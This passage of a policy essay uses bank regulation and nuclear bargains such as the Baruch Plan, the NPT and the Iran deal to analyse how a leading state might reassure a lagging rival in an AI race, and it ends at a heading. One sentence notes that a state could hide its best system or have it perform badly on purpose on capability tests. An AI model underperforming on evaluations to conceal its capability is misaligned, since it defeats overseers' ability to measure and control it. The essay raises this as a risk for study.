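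Officials let the thrifts stay open instead. Many believed the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. The Reagan administration opposed spending cash on the problem and did not want to alarm the public by closing hundreds of thrifts. The thrifts' regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, lowered their capital requirement from 5 percent of insured deposits to 3 percent. It also let them report capital they did not really have. A thrift that sold a mortgage at a loss could spread the loss over ten years and count the remainder as an asset. A thrift that took over an insolvent one could record the shortfall as goodwill, an intangible asset, and write it off over as long as 40 years. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up two-thirds of the capital that thrifts reported.

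Congress raised the deposit insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account and allowed thrifts to lend property developers the full appraised value of a project. An insolvent thrift could now attract insured deposits by offering high interest rates and lend the money to developers. Between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, the industry's assets grew by 56 percent, more than twice as fast as those of banks. Interest rates did fall in 1983, as officials had hoped, and many traditional thrifts became profitable again. But thrifts that were insolvent, not counting their intangible assets, still held 35 percent of the industry's assets and were free to grow.

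The Bank Board began to tighten its rules in late 1984, over the objections of the industry, the administration and influential members of Congress. By then the thrifts had made many of the bad loans. *Closing Troubled Financial Institutions* (1990) reports that the insurance fund became insolvent in 1986 and had a deficit of 75 billion dollars two years later. Curry and Shibut, in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, put the total cost at 152.9 billion dollars, of which taxpayers paid 123.8 billion and the industry paid the rest. Between 1986 and 1995, the government closed or otherwise dealt with 1,043 failed thrifts.

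Gambling explains only part of the difference between the $25 billion estimate and the $153 billion final bill. The estimate covered only thrifts that were already insolvent, and it assumed that they owed 10 percent more than their assets were worth. The final bill included others that failed later, many of them after property prices collapsed in the Southwest. The FDIC gave similar relief to mutual savings banks, which had the same trouble with interest rates, and FDIC historians note that this worked better. A national commission gave part of the credit to limits on the savings banks' growth and to more honest accounting. So it may be safe to give a failing institution time to recover if it cannot use that time to place bigger bets. A leader that helps a laggard faces a similar danger if the laggard can use the help to catch up.

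### Prompt corrective action

In 1991 Congress passed a law that gave regulators less freedom to delay. Its system of prompt corrective action, set out in the U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking* title, sorts banks into five categories. Regulators must impose set restrictions as a bank's capital falls and close the bank before its capital is gone.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage ratio |
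|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | Under 8% | Under 6% | Under 4.5% | Under 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Under 6% | Under 4% | Under 3% | Under 3% |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

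The first three ratios compare capital with risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a government bond. Total capital is the broadest measure. Tier 1 leaves out weaker forms of capital, such as certain long-term debts, and common equity tier 1 consists mainly of ordinary shares and retained profits. The leverage ratio compares tier 1 capital with all the bank's assets, whatever their risk. A bank must pass all four tests to be well or adequately capitalized, and failing even one can make it undercapitalized. The minimums in the second row were still in force in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the federal rule, *Minimum capital requirements*. The largest banks must also meet a supplementary leverage ratio of 3 percent.

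No bank, even a healthy one, may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized, so owners cannot take out their stake just before a failure.

An undercapitalized bank generally has 45 days to submit a capital restoration plan. The bank must explain how it will rebuild its capital, how much it will hold each year and what kinds of business it will do in the meantime. The regulator may accept the plan only if it is realistic and would not appreciably increase the bank's risk, so the recovery cannot depend on a lucky bet. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee that the bank will follow the plan, and may have to pay up to 5 percent of the bank's assets if it doesn't. Without an accepted plan, the bank cannot grow, and it generally cannot open branches, buy other companies or enter a new line of business.

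If the bank becomes significantly undercapitalized, or fails to produce an acceptable plan or carry it out, the regulator must go further. It must make the bank sell new shares or merge, restrict the bank's dealings with affiliated companies, and limit the interest it pays on deposits, so that it cannot attract money as the insolvent thrifts did. The regulator can skip these steps only if it decides they would not help. It can also make the bank shrink, end risky activities or dismiss its directors and senior executives. Senior executives cannot receive bonuses or pay rises without the regulator's permission.

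A bank becomes critically undercapitalized when its tangible equity, which excludes goodwill and most other intangible assets, falls to 2 percent of total assets. The regulator then has 90 days to appoint a receiver, normally the FDIC, to sell the bank or wind it up. It can do something else if the FDIC agrees and it puts its reasons in writing, but it must renew that decision every 90 days. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average in the quarter that begins 270 days after it became so, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The only exception is for a solvent, improving bank that the heads of the regulator and the FDIC certify as viable.

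In the example above, closing the bank at 2 percent would come far too late, because its owners prefer to gamble whenever they have less than 12 million of their own money at stake. Regulators therefore have to rely mostly on the earlier restrictions. These do little to reduce the owners' wish to gamble, but they make it harder for the bank to raise new money and put it into something risky.

Regulators relaxed the capital test for small banks in 2026. A 2018 law lets qualifying small banks meet a single leverage ratio instead of the risk-based ones and still count as well capitalized, according to the OCC (2026), which regulates national banks. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026) lowered that ratio from 9 percent to 8 percent, effective 1 July. A bank that stops meeting the conditions can now stay in the simpler system for four consecutive quarters, up from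 two. These banks can therefore hold less capital without losing the top rating, but the closure level has not changed.

### How the rules have worked

Regulators had little occasion to use prompt corrective action in its first fifteen years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO 2007), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the number of banks and thrifts below the adequate level fell from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005. The financial crisis followed, and 414 banks failed between 2008 and 2011.

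GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) covers the period from the start of 2006 to September 2010, during which 569 banks became undercapitalized or worse. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money. By the end of the period, only 30 had clearly recovered, 46 had merged or dissolved at little or no cost to the fund, and 223 were still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks.

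The median failure among the 270 banks cost the fund 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent for the 25 banks that failed without going through prompt corrective action. After allowing for differences in the banks' condition, GAO estimated that prompt corrective action reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but the effect was not statistically significant. A system that aims to close a bank while it still has equity worth 2 percent of its assets should not produce losses this large. The banks' assets must have been worth much less than their accounts showed, though a failed bank's loans also tend to sell cheaply.

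This comparison makes the system look somewhat worse than it is. It covers only banks that failed, so it leaves out any that held more capital to avoid the restrictions. FDIC officials told GAO that banks commonly did so. The 25 banks that bypassed the system were also generally larger and may have failed for different reasons, such as a sudden shortage of cash. GAO also did not measure whether the banks had gambled. Many of the losses probably came from property loans the banks already held when the crisis began.

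GAO blamed the use of capital as the trigger, because capital falls only when a bank recognizes a loss, and by then the loan may have been in trouble for a long time. Nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalized for no more than two quarters. Other measures gave earlier warning. In GAO's statistical model, a typical bank had a 2.8 percent chance of failing within a year, rising to 7.8 percent if its share of overdue and otherwise troubled loans was one standard deviation higher. Banks that lent heavily to a single sector were also more likely to fail.

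But better indicators would not have been enough. More than 80 percent of the banks that failed had been on a regulator's watch list, on average for more than a year. In many cases, the regulator took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or became undercapitalized. GAO therefore recommended that regulators consider additional triggers that would force them to act early. It acknowledged that more sensitive triggers would also catch more healthy banks.

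Silicon Valley Bank showed the same weakness in 2023, when it failed while officially well capitalized. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. At the end of 2022, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about 15 billion dollars less than its accounts showed, and its equity was about 16 billion. The rules did not require it to subtract those losses from its capital. On 9 March, customers withdrew 42 billion dollars, and regulators closed the bank the next day, before prompt corrective action had begun. The FDIC initially estimated the cost to its fund at about 20 billion dollars.

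Most of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit, so its depositors had good reason to watch it closely. But they stayed until there was bad news and then left together, instead of demanding more interest as the risk grew, as the depositors in the example would have done. The government also chose to protect all of them, including the uninsured ones.

### Charter value

If regulators tend to act late, it helps when a bank has its own reasons to be careful. One reason is its charter value, the future profit it would lose by failing. Suppose the bank in the example, with 2 million dollars of capital, also has a loyal customer base that will be worth 10 million if it survives. Caution is now worth 12 million to the owners. Gambling gives them an even chance of 24 million or nothing, which is also worth 12 million on average. The charter value reduces their incentive to gamble as much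 as an extra 10 million of capital would.

The economist Michael Keeley used this idea in 1990 to explain why American banks had become riskier. Deposit insurance had existed since the 1930s, but for decades few banks failed. Keeley argued that limits on competition had made a bank charter so valuable that owners did not want to risk losing it. As those limits weakened, profits fell and banks had less reason to be careful. He found that large banking companies with a high market value relative to the book value of their assets held more capital and paid less interest on large, uninsured deposits, a sign that depositors thought them safer. The evidence fits his argument but does not prove it, because a well-managed bank could be both valuable and safe without one causing the other.

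Thomas Hellmann, Kevin Murdock and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the condition more exactly in a model they published in 2000. A careful bank earns a profit of *R* each year. If it counts a dollar next year as worth δ dollars today, its charter value is *V* = *R*/(1 − δ). A gamble would bring in an extra expected profit of *g* this year, but with probability *f* it would fail and the bank would close. The bank stays careful if:

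*g* ≤ *f*δ*V*

For example, a bank that earns 2 million dollars a year and has a δ of 0.9 has a charter value of 20 million. If a gamble fails a quarter of the time, the bank will take it only if the extra profit is more than 4.5 million. If competition halves the bank's yearly profit, it will take the gamble for any extra profit above 2.25 million.

Capital requirements can also backfire in the model. Making a bank hold more capital puts more of its owners' money at risk, which encourages caution. But capital is expensive, so the requirement also lowers the bank's future profits and therefore its charter value. The three economists proposed combining capital requirements with a limit on the interest that banks may pay on deposits, which would protect those profits. The savings and loan crisis shows why this might help. Insolvent thrifts bid up interest rates to attract deposits, which raised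 costs for banks and careful thrifts and gave them less reason to be careful.

The conditional payment in the worked example acts as a charter value that the leader gives the laggard. The warning about capital requirements also applies, because a leader that heavily restricts a cautious laggard's ordinary use of AI makes the laggard's future poorer and leaves it with less to lose by gambling.

### Where a state differs from a bank

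The banking system needs a measure of how close a bank is to failure, an authority that can act on that measure, and something for the bank to lose if it gambles. Only the last of these carries over easily to states.

A state in a technology race has no equivalent of a bank's capital ratio. A bank's temptation to gamble grows steadily as its capital shrinks, but in the model by Stafford and colleagues, a lagging state's temptation does not simply grow with the number of months it is behind. It depends partly on how much the government minds losing, which the government may hide or exaggerate. A bank can also misstate the value of its loans, but an examiner can check the files.

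States also have no regulator above them. The FDIC can take over a bank without the owners' consent, but nobody can put a government into receivership, and the laggard would see an attempt to shut down its AI programme by force as the attack it feared. A leader that acted as regulator would also gain from slowing its rival, so the laggard would have little reason to trust its judgements. Bank supervisors have had conflicts of interest too. The thrifts owned the regional Federal Home Loan Banks that supervised them, according to the FDIC history, and this may have made the supervisors too lenient, whereas a leader would be more likely to be too harsh.

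Even without a regulator, a conditional benefit gives the losing state something to forfeit. But a bank earns its charter value from its own customers, under laws that protect its property, whereas the losing state would depend on a rival to keep providing the benefit, possibly after that rival had won.

The two cases also differ in who is harmed when a gamble fails. A bank's losses pass to an insurer that has agreed to bear them and collects premiums in return, whereas a disaster with advanced AI would also harm countries that were never part of the race and had no say in the risk.

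### A schedule of triggers between states

States could still follow the 1991 law in one respect, by fixing their response in advance. Regulators in the 1980s had legal power over the thrifts but faced strong political pressure to wait. A leader would face similar pressure, since paying a rival is likely to be unpopular until the danger is obvious, and by then the laggard may already have decided to gamble. The two states could agree early on which events would oblige each of them to act.

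| Trigger | What the laggard does | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|
| Either state starts training a system above an agreed size | Reports the project and its planned safety tests | Does the same, and begins paying a modest benefit |
| The leader passes agreed capability tests first | Submits a plan within 45 days for continuing without deploying untested systems | Increases the benefit, on condition that the laggard follows the plan |
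| The laggard has a system that might win if deployed untested | Holds the system back and admits inspectors | Pays the full benefit, and shows that its own systems are safe |

The middle row is based on the capital restoration plan. A plan would be acceptable only if it did not increase the danger, so the laggard could not propose to recover by taking a greater risk. There would be no equivalent of closing a bank, so if the laggard broke the agreement, the leader could do little more than stop paying.

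Regulators can tighten restrictions as a bank weakens because the bank cannot refuse. But a state can leave the agreement at any time, so the schedule would have to offer a larger benefit with each new restriction.

Payments that rise as a state appears more desperate or dangerous create a moral hazard of their own. They give the state a reason to appear that way, or even to build a system it would not otherwise have built, so that the leader will pay it to hold back. The leader could limit the problem by fixing the total in advance and using the triggers only to set when each part is due.

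The measures would probably lag, as bank capital does. The size of a training project is a poor indicator of improvements in method that let a smaller project achieve the same result. Capability tests apply only to existing systems, so they may reveal a change months after the engineers first expected it. A state could also keep its best system secret or have it perform badly on purpose, much as the thrifts reported capital they did not have. A government's view of its chances could change in a day, after one intelligence report, just as Silicon Valley Bank's customers lost confidence long before its next quarterly accounts were due.

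Using several indicators and setting the triggers early would help, as GAO recommended for banks, but false alarms may be more dangerous between states than in banking. A healthy bank that is wrongly flagged faces extra paperwork and perhaps slower growth. A government officially told that it is losing may start to consider a gamble it had not thought about before, which is close to Tan's worry about inspections late in a race. The first triggers should therefore probably depend on what both states are building, not on which is ahead.

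## Nuclear bargains that traded technology for restraint

In 1946 the United States alone had the atomic bomb, and it offered to give up that monopoly if other countries accepted international control of the technology. The Soviet Union, which was working hard to catch up, refused and built its own bomb. No other historical case comes closer to a leader making an offer to a rival that is behind. Later nuclear bargains were more successful, but mostly with countries that were not trying to overtake the United States.

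### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan on 14 June 1946. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority, which would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security and would license and inspect the rest. The Authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium, and it alone could do research on atomic explosives. Countries could still use research reactors, produce radioactive tracers for science and, to some extent, generate power, with fuel and licences from the Authority.

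In return, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and give the Authority full information on how to produce atomic energy. But it would do this only after the control system was working and members had agreed on punishments. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a country that broke the rules.

The order of these steps favoured the Americans. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe it as a hidden American veto. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its resources at the start, while the United States kept its bombs and its secrets. If the Americans then walked away, they would have learned a great deal and lost little. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time, writing that Moscow's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific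 progress and of its uranium supplies. Under the plan, Moscow had to give up both before Washington decided whether to continue.

In the worked example, a laggard that doubted the leader's promise risked only not being paid. Here it also risked ending up worse off than if it had never agreed. Suppose a completed deal would be worth *B* to the laggard, and opening its facilities only to see the leader withdraw would leave it worse off by *C*. The laggard should accept only if it thinks the probability that the leader will finish the process is at least *C*/(*B* + *C*). That threshold is 50 percent if *B* and *C* are equal, and 67 percent if *C* is twice *B*.

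Other plans put the steps in a different order.

| Plan | First steps | What happens to American bombs | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush, November 1945 | Countries share basic science, then gradually accept inspection | The US converts them to peaceful uses at the end | UN inspectors |
| Baruch, June 1946 | The Authority surveys raw materials and takes control of dangerous plants | The US disposes of them once control works | Fixed punishments, no veto |
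| Gromyko, June 1946 | All countries ban atomic weapons | The US destroys them within three months | Each country's own laws, under the Security Council veto |

Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, wanted to begin with the exchange of scientific information, which would have given the Soviet Union an early benefit. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a plan that reversed the risk. The United States, the only country with bombs, would have had to destroy them before anyone could be sure that others were not building some. It found this unacceptable, for much the same reason that the Soviet Union objected to Baruch's plan.

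Baruch made the removal of the veto his central demand. This antagonised the Soviet Union, which lagged behind in nuclear technology, and would probably have done little to protect the United States. Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, even by going to war, whatever the voting rules in the Security Council. According to OSTI's *international control*, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the State Department study on which Baruch based his plan, had deliberately left enforcement out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

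The same report made a better proposal, which Baruch partly kept, to spread the Authority's reactors and plants across several countries so that no country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. This would have given the laggard some insurance against a breakdown, but Baruch's plan required the laggard to disclose its resources before it received any of that insurance.

### Why Moscow refused

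Russian archives suggest that better terms might not have been enough. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Stalin's foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. The Soviet position then shifted a little. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that Moscow seemed to oppose any kind of verification, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. He may not have wanted an agreement, though, since he also had an interest in making the American offer look bad. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

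In December 1946, ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because Moscow had a veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Many American officials did not want the deal either. They saw the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe, and Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating only for propaganda. The administration also underestimated the Soviets. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. Bush and the chemist James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but most policymakers expected the monopoly to last much longer. A state that confident in its lead sees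 little reason to offer a rival benefits in exchange for restraint.

Inspection was another obstacle, because checks thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet military secrets to a likely enemy. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, attributes the plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and describes the power they surrender in arms control as largely symbolic. Stalin, however, would have given up real power. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer thinking in Washington would have saved the plan.

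The failure is therefore only weak evidence about reassurance. The offer contained few benefits, neither government clearly wanted it to succeed, and the Soviet Union could do without it. Being second to build the bomb was not ruinous, because a rival's larger arsenal matters much less to a country that can retaliate against any attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point where an AI advantage would level off in this way. A laggard that expects permanent defeat has more to gain from a deal than Stalin had, but it would also have more to fear if the leader broke it.

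### Atoms for Peace

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a more modest bargain, in which an international agency would supply nuclear material for medicine, farming and electricity. The United States began to share research reactors, fuel and training with countries that promised to use them peacefully. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. It had far less power than the authority Baruch had proposed, since it did not own the world's uranium or run its dangerous plants. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, points out that geologists had by then found uranium to be much more common than previously thought, so controlling the mines was no longer practical.

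The agency mainly checks that civilian material stays in civilian use. A country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors compare these records with what they find, measure samples, and fit seals and cameras so they can tell if anyone removes material between visits. They concentrate on amounts large enough for a bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

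This method works less well when a country declares nothing. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme while they checked its declared material. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but each country can choose whether to accept it.

Atoms for Peace was aimed at countries that had no bomb and, in most cases, no serious plan to build one. It gave the Soviet Union no reason to slow its arms build-up. Moscow at first dismissed the programme as propaganda, and the two superpowers went on to build tens of thousands of weapons.

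### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union later found they shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb. By the end of 1966 they had agreed on the core of a treaty, which offered those countries nothing in return. Many of them objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), which also models such bargains mathematically, describes how these countries won concessions. According to a 1958 American intelligence estimate, several of them could have built a bomb within about a decade, so the superpowers particularly wanted them to join.

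The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised that they would never acquire them and would accept IAEA inspection. The five that had already tested a weapon could keep theirs but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Article IV committed all members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy. Article III required that inspections not hamper a country's economic or technological development.

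Not all historians see this as a trade. Swango (2014), whom Stafford and Trager discuss, argues that in 1968 the United States did not consider itself bound to help countries merely because they had given up nuclear weapons, and that it was willing to supply some countries outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the treaty could not have passed without the promise of civilian help, which is probably true. But Swango's second point matters more for reassurance, because a country that can get the technology without joining loses nothing by staying out. After 1974, most major suppliers began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements. Gibbons (2020) found that some countries then joined the treaty because they wanted the technology.

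President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might soon be many more nuclear powers. There are nine today, although about 40 countries have the technical ability to build a bomb. Help with civilian nuclear technology probably kept the number down, but so did American and Soviet protection of allies, the cost of a weapons programme and, in many countries, a lack of interest.

These countries also faced a different choice from a state that is losing a race. West Germany, Japan and Sweden could all have built a bomb, but none of them could have hoped to win an arms race against the United States, and two were American allies. China, which was closer to being a rival, tested a bomb in 1964 and did not join the treaty until 1992, as one of the five recognised nuclear powers. The treaty therefore shows that technology can help persuade countries to stay out of a race, but it provides little evidence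 about whether the same offer would stop a rival that is close behind.

### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

A state that accepts civilian nuclear technology also learns skills it could use to build weapons. Political scientists disagree about how often this has happened. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) draws on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements for civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. After accounting for other influences, it finds that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced a security threat. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) examines technical help from the IAEA. It finds that countries receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the processes that turn uranium into reactor fuel and deal with it after use, were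 more likely to be pursuing weapons.

Christoph Bluth and others debated Fuhrmann in print in 2010. The main difficulty is establishing causation, because a government that already wants a bomb has a special reason to ask for civilian nuclear help.

An invented example shows how misleading the figures could be. Suppose 10 of 100 countries want the bomb and will start a programme whatever happens. Nine of them obtain civilian help, as do 41 of the other 90. Then 9 of the 50 countries with help start a programme, compared with 1 of the 50 without it. Countries with help are nine times as likely to start a programme, even though the help made no difference.

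Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing countries that face similar threats, but they cannot observe what a government secretly intends. Also, only about seven countries built a bomb or tested a nuclear device between 1950 and 2000, so judging one or two of them differently can noticeably change an estimate.

Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), compared countries with and without nuclear power programmes and found little evidence that those with programmes were more likely to seek or build weapons. He argues that nuclear power gives a country useful skills, but also makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. A country that depends on imported fuel for its electricity would suffer if its suppliers cut it off.

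The two findings conflict less than they may seem to, because Fuhrmann counted cooperation agreements, many of which covered research and training, while Miller looked at power programmes. A supplier cannot take back the knowledge a country gains from training, but it can withhold the fuel and spare parts that a power station needs every year, so help with power stations is closer to a conditional benefit.

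A large relative effect can also be small in absolute terms. If a country has, for illustration, a 1 in 500 chance of starting a weapons programme in any year, its chance over 20 years is about 4 percent. If help triples the yearly risk, the chance rises to about 11 percent. Civilian help could therefore be dangerous even though the great majority of recipients never seek a bomb. Stafford and Trager point out that Fuhrmann's study also found that joining the NPT made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. On balance, the evidence favours giving help with strict conditions over refusing it or giving it freely.

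### India's test of 1974

India shows how the help could reach a weapons programme. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water the reactor needed. India promised to use both peacefully, but IAEA inspectors did not monitor the reactor. Indian scientists trained in North America, and the United States had published the chemistry for separating plutonium from used fuel. India built its own separation plant in the 1960s, extracted plutonium from CIRUS fuel and used it in a nuclear explosion on 18 May 1974.

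The Indian government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it had kept its promise. Canada disagreed and cut off nuclear cooperation. The United States had supplied part of what India needed for the test, but kept sending fuel to an Indian power station for several years. The main suppliers formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their export rules.

Because of the test, India spent decades with little access to foreign reactors and uranium. But in 2008 the suppliers, at American urging, exempted it from their ban, although it still had nuclear weapons and had not joined the NPT. By then the United States cared more about having India as a partner than about continuing the punishment. A leader may find it equally hard to withhold a benefit for long from a state whose friendship it needs.

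Summerscales lists France, India and Pakistan as countries that turned peaceful nuclear help into weapons. The NPT made only France's programme legitimate, though Summerscales says it did so for all three. India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, which does not recognise them as nuclear powers.

### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

The United States and North Korea made a much more specific bargain in October 1994. North Korea had joined the NPT in 1985, but inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. The next year it removed fuel containing enough plutonium for several bombs from its reactor at Yongbyon. The Clinton administration considered bombing the site before former president Jimmy Carter helped restart negotiations.

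| Promise | By whom | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the Yongbyon reactor and its plutonium plant, under inspection | North Korea | It kept the freeze until December 2002 |
| Stop building two larger reactors | North Korea | It never finished them |
| Follow a 1992 agreement with South Korea that banned uranium enrichment | North Korea | It broke this with a secret programme |
| Arrange for two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003 | United States | Work fell years behind, and nobody finished them |
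| Supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year | United States | Deliveries were often late, and stopped at the end of 2002 |
| Move towards normal relations | Both | Washington eased some sanctions, mostly in 2000, but neither side opened an embassy |

In October 2002 the Bush administration accused North Korea of secretly trying to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. American officials said the North Koreans had admitted it, which North Korea denied. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted the reactor and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. It tested its first bomb in October 2006.

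Both sides failed to keep their promises. The United States and its partners were slow to deliver the reactors and the oil, partly because Congress disliked the deal and was reluctant to pay for it. But North Korea's enrichment effort was the more serious breach, because it went against the agreement's purpose. Inspectors could see that the plutonium plant was idle, but they had no regular access to places where North Korea might be enriching uranium, so it could comply on plutonium while secretly enriching uranium.

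North Korea also had less to lose than the two reactors' cost of about 4.6 billion dollars suggests. It would have received them only after many years, and its electricity grid could not have handled them without major repairs. If its leaders thought there was a one in four chance that anyone would complete the reactors, the promise was worth little more than a billion dollars, even before allowing for the delay. The oil arrived sooner but was worth far less. But a bomb might protect the government from invasion, a danger that must have seemed more real after President Bush included North Korea in an "axis of evil" in January 2002.

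The agreement still delayed North Korea's plutonium program. For eight years the country separated no plutonium at Yongbyon, and it never completed the larger reactors, which could have produced enough for many bombs a year. Whether the delay justified the concessions depends on what would have happened without the agreement, which could have been a war.

### Paying for a threat

Critics in Congress called the Agreed Framework a reward for blackmail. North Korea had broken its inspection agreement, threatened to leave the NPT and received an offer of two reactors, while countries that had followed the rules had to buy theirs. If threats win concessions, the same state may make more of them, and others may copy it.

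Suppose a government that does not want a bomb can build a worrying nuclear programme for 1 billion dollars. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that a frightened rival will pay it 4 billion to stop, the programme has an expected profit of 1 billion. Making the payment conditional on later good behaviour does not remove this incentive, because the government builds the programme before it signs a deal.

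North Korea's later conduct gives the objection some support. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that it was hiding an underground nuclear site at Kumchang-ri, and North Korea demanded several hundred million dollars to let the Americans inspect it. It agreed to a visit in 1999, and the United States sent food aid at about the same time, although American officials denied that the aid was payment. The visitors found empty tunnels. North Korea also offered to stop exporting missiles in return for large yearly payments, which the United States refused to make.

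There is less evidence that other countries copied North Korea. No wave of new nuclear programmes followed the 1994 deal, perhaps because trying the same thing risks sanctions or an attack, and North Korea endured years of poverty and isolation. Imitation may be a greater danger with AI, because a country can build a large computing centre for ordinary commercial reasons and then ask others to pay it not to use the centre for something dangerous.

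A leader can weaken the incentive by offering benefits to every state that holds back, before any of them becomes a threat. The NPT did this, at least on paper. Such an offer costs more at first, because some of the money goes to states that would have held back anyway, but a state no longer has to frighten anyone to be paid. Some of the incentive would remain, because the leader would still have to offer more to a dangerous rival than to a harmless one.

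### The Iran deal

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme for 10 to 15 years in return for relief from most nuclear-related sanctions. Iran disconnected about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67 percent, enough for power stations but far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It also removed the core of a reactor that could have made plutonium, and gave inspectors wider access. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months before the deal.

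These benefits were large enough that losing them would hurt Iran. Its oil exports roughly doubled, to more than two million barrels a day, and it regained access to money that foreign banks had frozen. It ordered about 200 aircraft from Boeing and Airbus. But many large banks still refused to deal with Iran, because the United States kept other sanctions in place and might bring back the ones it had lifted.

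President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored the American sanctions. He argued that the limits would expire too soon and did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, apart from brief, minor excesses of heavy water, so the United States broke the deal first. Iran's oil exports fell to well under half a million barrels a day, and Airbus had delivered only three aircraft to Iran.

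Iran kept to the limits for another year while European governments looked for ways to preserve some of its trade. They achieved very little, because European companies feared losing the American market more than the Iranian one. From mid-2019 Iran exceeded the limits one after another. It began enriching to 60 percent in April 2021, and by June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms at that level, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

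On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its inspection obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three of them. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. In August, Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring United Nations sanctions, which took effect again at the end of September.

That process was a clever answer to the argument over Baruch's veto. Once a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. But if the United States broke its promise, Iran had no comparable remedy and could only stop keeping its own.

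The benefits gave Iran a reason to comply, and for three years it mostly did, but they gave the United States no reason to stay in the deal. A new president could end American participation by himself because the Senate had never approved the deal as a treaty. North Korea cheated where inspectors could not see, whereas the United States left the Iran deal openly and suffered little immediate harm. A laggard in an AI race would have good reason to study the American withdrawal.

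### How writers on AI use the precedent

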